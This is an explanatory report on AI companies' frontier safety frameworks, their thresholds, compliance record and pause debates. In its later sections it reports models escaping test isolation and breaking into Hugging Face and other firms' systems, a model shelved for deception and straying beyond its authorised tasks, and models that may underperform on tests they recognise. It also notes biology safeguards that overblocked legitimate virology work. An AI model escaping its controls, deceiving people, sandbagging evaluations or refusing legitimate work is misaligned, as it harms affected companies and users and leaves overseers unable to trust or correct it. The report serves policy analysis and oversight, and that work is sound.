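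In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say a complete rule would have two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. For example, a company might promise that if novices using its model can complete more than half the steps of a test task, its classifiers will block 99.9% of requests for help with such tasks. The company would also explain why that figure keeps the remaining risk at a level it considers acceptable. Published frameworks are rarely this precise.

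### From one policy to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

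Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described limits on how people could use a dangerous model, and eleven described security for the model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

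### The biological weapons threshold

In early 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Companies can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test for this ability indirectly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions.

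In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models, and it treated that uncertainty as reason enough to use them.

Anthropic had outlined its plans for ASL-3 the previous October, calling the description non-binding. Besides vetted access and misuse classifiers, it planned slower monitoring, in which a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a better model. It also planned a procedure for quickly finding and fixing new jailbreaks.

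Anthropic planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to authorise access and by planting fake weights that would reveal an intruder. But it narrowed the security standard shortly before using it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

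Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places that model at CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty".

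Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those safeguards still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic reduced false alarms in August. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either.

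The company must also check that the safeguards work. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do this. It reported in October that it had met the goal, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

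These decisions take a lot of judgement. Anthropic has to decide what counts as meaningful help, which weaknesses are serious enough to keep a model below CB-2, and how to treat doubt. In 2025, uncertainty about the lower threshold led it to add safeguards. In September 2026, some uncertainty about the higher threshold did not, though in that case Anthropic had concluded that the model was below that threshold.

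Anthropic can also rewrite the threshold, as it did for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". In 2025 the higher threshold was about helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources, while in the 2026 system cards it is about whether a model can replace rare experts. The two differ enough that an outsider can't easily tell which one a model would reach first.

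### Why a test may miss a danger

Users may get more out of a model than its testers did. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. A user who makes 20 attempts, and can recognise a good answer, has an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had not used repeated attempts, and that some had not let the model reason in writing before it answered. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

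Users also keep finding better tools and techniques after a model's release, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Tests are often better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If a model can't answer textbook questions about pathogens, it probably can't guide a novice through making one. But a model that answers them all may still be no help with laboratory work. Once a model does well on the available tests, the company has to weigh other evidence, such as the opinions of experts who have tried to misuse it. OpenAI calls its final decision a "holistic judgment" and says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

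Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Readers also pointed out that the threshold's wording was unclear, since doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling the improvement in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the improvement in capabilities.

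Models may also do worse on purpose when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Companies also have to decide how closely to watch a model before they know how capable it is. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but doubted that the company's tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

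### How the frameworks compare

The table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules as of 2026, and those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as METR described them in December 2025. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Company | Main risks covered | Threshold for biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | Could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon | Classifiers, vetted access, security for weights, regular risk reports |
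| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats | Required before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause more expected harm "at severe scale" | Security for weights, limits on use, conditions for halting release and development |
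| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario such as a small, low-skilled group doing complex laboratory work | Security for weights, limits on use, a halt to development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Relies heavily on benchmark scores | Security for weights, limits on use, conditions for halting release only |

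OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, so other companies' releases don't make its threshold harder to reach. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so the answer depends on what else is available. One careless developer could therefore lower the standard for others, which is also a problem with DeepSeek's tiers.

xAI's benchmark scores leave less room for argument about whether a model has passed a threshold. But someone still has to choose the benchmark and the score, and neither may correspond closely to real danger. Microsoft defends descriptive thresholds on the ground that people's understanding of these risks is still developing.

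Companies also differ in who makes the decision and who can question it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, gained new powers over outside reviews in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an internal group of leaders an advisory role. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model.

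| Company | Who decides | Outside review | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company leaders, including a dedicated risk officer | The Trust can request reviews of risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers | Anthropic amends the policy and publishes the changes |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts | For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lawyers oversee updates, a board committee sees major ones, and OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days |
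| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | The company, with some internal oversight | Each states an intention to involve outsiders | The company, under its own update procedure |

An outside review can be narrower than it sounds. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and ten working days of API access, to see whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They should be able to see much more than testers with API access.

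### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

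The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, even though companies can copy governance practices from other industries without solving new scientific problems. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors in risk management, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

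Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has complied with its framework. Many companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A company can meet such a commitment by considering a pause and then continuing development. Others promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, or don't make clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for improving safety than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

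Companies have a reasonable case for some flexibility. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But the precise deadline also made the lapse visible, which a requirement to test "at appropriate intervals" would not have done.

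The scores need some caution because SaferAI researchers had helped design the risk management approach behind the criteria, and scoring involves judgement. The study also measures whether a commitment appears in a document, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a company could score well and then ignore its own rules.

Some companies have also changed their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause and adding regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It has revised the policy four times since. As of early December, the latest version Anthropic (2026) listed was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet new legal requirements and kept its *Preparedness Framework*. In August it announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

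### OpenAI's move to safety cases

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

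Under an if-then rule, a company can say for years that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once the model is capable enough, the company needs another reason to believe it is safe. OpenAI's answer is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. With a safety case, the company has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas an if-then rule may let it proceed because its tests found no danger.

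A safety case has four parts, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). For a model that knows a lot about pathogens, they might look like this:

- The objective is to keep the model from making a biological attack noticeably more likely.
- The argument is that novices can't get past the safeguards, and that experts gain little from the model.
- The evidence comes from attempts to break the safeguards and from trials with novices and experts.
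- The scope is use through an API with the classifiers running. If the company published the weights, the argument would no longer hold.

A company may also argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The last argument is hard to support, as Anthropic's August risk report illustrates. Its assessment of misalignment is organised much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but a later one is only that catastrophic harm from widespread, undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

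On 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

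The change brings scrutiny forward to the stage when the Hugging Face break-in happened. A framework that applies only at release would not have covered a model that escaped during testing. OpenAI's older rules required safeguards during development, but only for models the company had already recognised as being at the Critical level.

OpenAI acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that developers did not plan. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether its safety case is good enough, whereas a nuclear operator in Britain has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to operate.

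## Have companies kept their safety promises?

Most developers judge for themselves whether they have kept their own rules, as OpenAI does with its safety cases, but outsiders have checked some promises. The most thorough study covers an older set, the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024.

### The White House commitments of 2023

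Wang and colleagues broke the companies' eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its commitments. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
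|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
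| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

The average company scored 53% overall. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

The paper's summary puts the average score for securing model weights at 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the scores in its detailed table average 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the table and zero in the text. On either count, most of the signatories had published no adequate evidence that they protected their weights.

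The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Excluding that commitment would lower the overall average to about 47%.

These scores measure only what companies disclosed, but just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Points could also be easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

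The study also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 companies received credit for describing what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap in scores partly reflects differences that existed before anyone signed.

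### Rules that companies read narrowly

Safety frameworks should be easier to check than the White House pledges, because they link particular test results to particular safeguards. A company can fail to honour a framework by breaking a rule, by reading the rule so narrowly that it doesn't apply, or by rewriting it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that all three happened between August 2025 and February 2026, and describes how the companies defended themselves. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

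OpenAI's disputed release was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's *Preparedness Framework* this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

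OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, its defence has a weakness, because a company can't show that its model lacks an ability it has no way to measure. When Anthropic faced similar doubt about Claude Opus 4, it added the safeguards. OpenAI could also have corrected the framework before the release, when the change would have looked less like an excuse.

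On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety documentation for the Deep Think update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that people had therefore used an unannounced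 frontier model for seven days.

Google said it had run more evaluations, so it may have kept its promise to do so. The timing of the releases also doesn't prove that Deep Think used the newer model. But Google's first answer was inadequate even if accurate, because the promise covered any material increase in performance, whichever model produced it. A score on abstract puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so someone needed to run the other tests.

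### A rule that xAI broke

xAI's case leaves less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it published a full safety framework, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. One rule said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

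xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, because the agent acts with less supervision than a chatbot and could do more damage if it escaped control. xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. This could mean that the rule had begun to influence the company, or that xAI had learned to aim for the number. The score alone can't settle which.

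The breach was easy to spot because xAI had set a numerical limit. A company therefore runs a greater risk of embarrassment if it writes precise rules, which gives it a reason to be vague.

Anthropic has admitted to smaller breaches, which, unlike xAI, it found and published itself. Besides the late tests, it reported in October 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin its policy specified. The margin was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said no available method could estimate this confidently and relied on rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal and loosened the requirement in the next version of its policy.

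### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The most important change to any company's framework, Anthropic's change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, broke no rule. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

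By May 2025, the promise already allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if it could not immediately put in place the stronger safeguards a model needed.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic split its safeguards into those it planned to adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

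Anthropic kept some narrower commitments, which depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors that have such models, or will have them soon, can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
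- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival. That is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners, and when the original promise would have mattered most.

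### The reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen".

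Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy before joining Anthropic, gave a different reason. Under the old rules, deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which he said created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he thought that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy and that ambitious goals would work better.

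Anthropic also reviewed the policy's first two and a half years. It credited the policy with pushing it to build more accurate classifiers for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which didn't settle how dangerous they were. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

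Some of the safeguards needed for more dangerous models also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

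Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the goals public targets and grades its own progress towards them. If its main justification for going ahead is that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

### What critics made of it

The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the change in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and compute providers would not tolerate commitments that hurt their returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the change "a matter of trust" because, he wrote, Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

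The critics have a strong point about timing. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had led to any pause. Anyone who believed the old commitment now has reason to doubt the new ones, which the company can also revise. Anthropic can fairly answer that it changed the rule openly and explained why, and that outsiders would find it harder to notice a company keeping a strict rule but interpreting it loosely.

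Gallagher and Anthropic agree on more than the dispute suggests. Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the adequacy of every frontier developer's safety arguments.

A later event gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the report was about a single model and the statement to shareholders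 was about where the company's research is heading.

If the finding had required an immediate halt, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to rely on its doubts about Mythos 5.2 and say the threshold had not been met. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be candid about its risks. The finding also matters less when the company has to do so little in response.

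Commercial pressure on Anthropic has grown since then. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it raised more than $81 billion in its share offering on 19 November. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led a public statement on the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

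### The version in force

Version 3.4 was still in force at Anthropic in early December, and none of the revisions since February had restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which was already true. The company delayed training its latest model in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so it can still choose to slow down without a rule requiring it.

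Version 3.4 also rewrote the threshold for AI research. Anthropic now considers it met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose better algorithms and more compute normally make training nine times as effective each year. Two normal years would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so Anthropic would have to expect an 81-fold improvement in a single year. Because of the words "or expects", the company can declare the threshold met before any existing model has reached it, as it did in November.

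The same version reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the minimum is now 200 employees. However, the company must now indicate where it has removed material from public reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". A study that counted only broken rules would miss all four cases, because a company that rewrites a promise can then comply with the new version.

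### When a rule changed a decision

OpenAI provides the best evidence that internal rules can work. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (cited in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

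OpenAI gave up a planned release while its competitors kept selling their models, which makes this decision much stronger evidence than a published test report. The commercial loss was limited, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that might deceive customers or exceed its instructions, and it made the decision only months after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The safety standard may have decided the matter, or OpenAI might have held the model back without it.

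According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over a different kind of rule. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But a company may not know whether a customer respects its limits. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's rules, because a person had made the final decision.

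Anthropic's looser goals have also produced some results. In February, the company had only "moderate confidence" that it could build an automated system for attacking its own classifiers by January 2027, but it reported finishing in October. This suggests that a non-binding public deadline can motivate work. However, the goal cost Anthropic no sales, and the company itself judged that it had succeeded.

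### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, with an A worth 4.0.

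| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

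Companies scored lowest on preparation for extreme risks from future AI, with none above a D+. The reviewers also found that some published frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. At xAI, they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, which fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that earns a C+. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is much too large to be a result of rounding.

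The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could lose marks on both without breaking any commitment. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about their security.

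The institute publishes the index twice a year, and some of the Summer grades are already out of date. The reviewers criticised Z.ai and DeepSeek for having no published safety framework. Z.ai helped publish one for open-weight models in November, and DeepSeek released its policy on 3 December.

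## Can a company slow down while its rivals continue?

A company that slows down alone loses sales and some of its lead, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay brings, which may not be much if its rivals continue. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and many people at other companies agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July acknowledging that no single developer could afford to stop.

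Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain what would have to change for companies to slow down. In some races, they would do so if they could check on each other, but in others checking isn't enough.

### When verification is enough

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. In both tables below, A's score comes first, and a higher score is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by continuing while the other pauses:

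| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

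In an assurance game, the companies take the danger more seriously, so each would rather pause together than get ahead alone:

| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from continuing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Two companies that both want to pause may still race because neither trusts the other enough. Verification, a reliable way for each to see what the other is doing, solves this without any penalty.

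By the same calculation, continuing in the prisoner's dilemma scores exactly one point more than pausing for every value of *p*. If A can verify that B has paused, A learns only that it can now score 4 by continuing. To make pausing the better choice, verification has to come with a penalty of more than one point for continuing, or with some other consequence.

A could threaten to resume if B does. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, B gains one point in the round when it cheats and loses one in every later round. The threat depends on verification, because A can't respond to cheating it can't see. But it won't deter B if B expects a single round of cheating to give it a decisive lead.

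Frontier AI also has more than two developers. Suppose a pause fails if even one developer refuses to join, and a company has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to join. The chance that all four join is 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), which is too low for the company to pause even in the assurance game.

AI leaders often talk as if they were in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would gain by continuing even if its rivals stopped, also wants them to stop, so it has a reason to talk the same way.

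A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the rough example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds quickly itself, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then seem to worsen the odds for everybody. But several companies can each believe this about themselves, which gives them all the same reason to continue.

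### Why holding back a release is not enough

Delaying a release does little about risks that arise while a company is training or testing a model. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

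Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This happened because a test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, and Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

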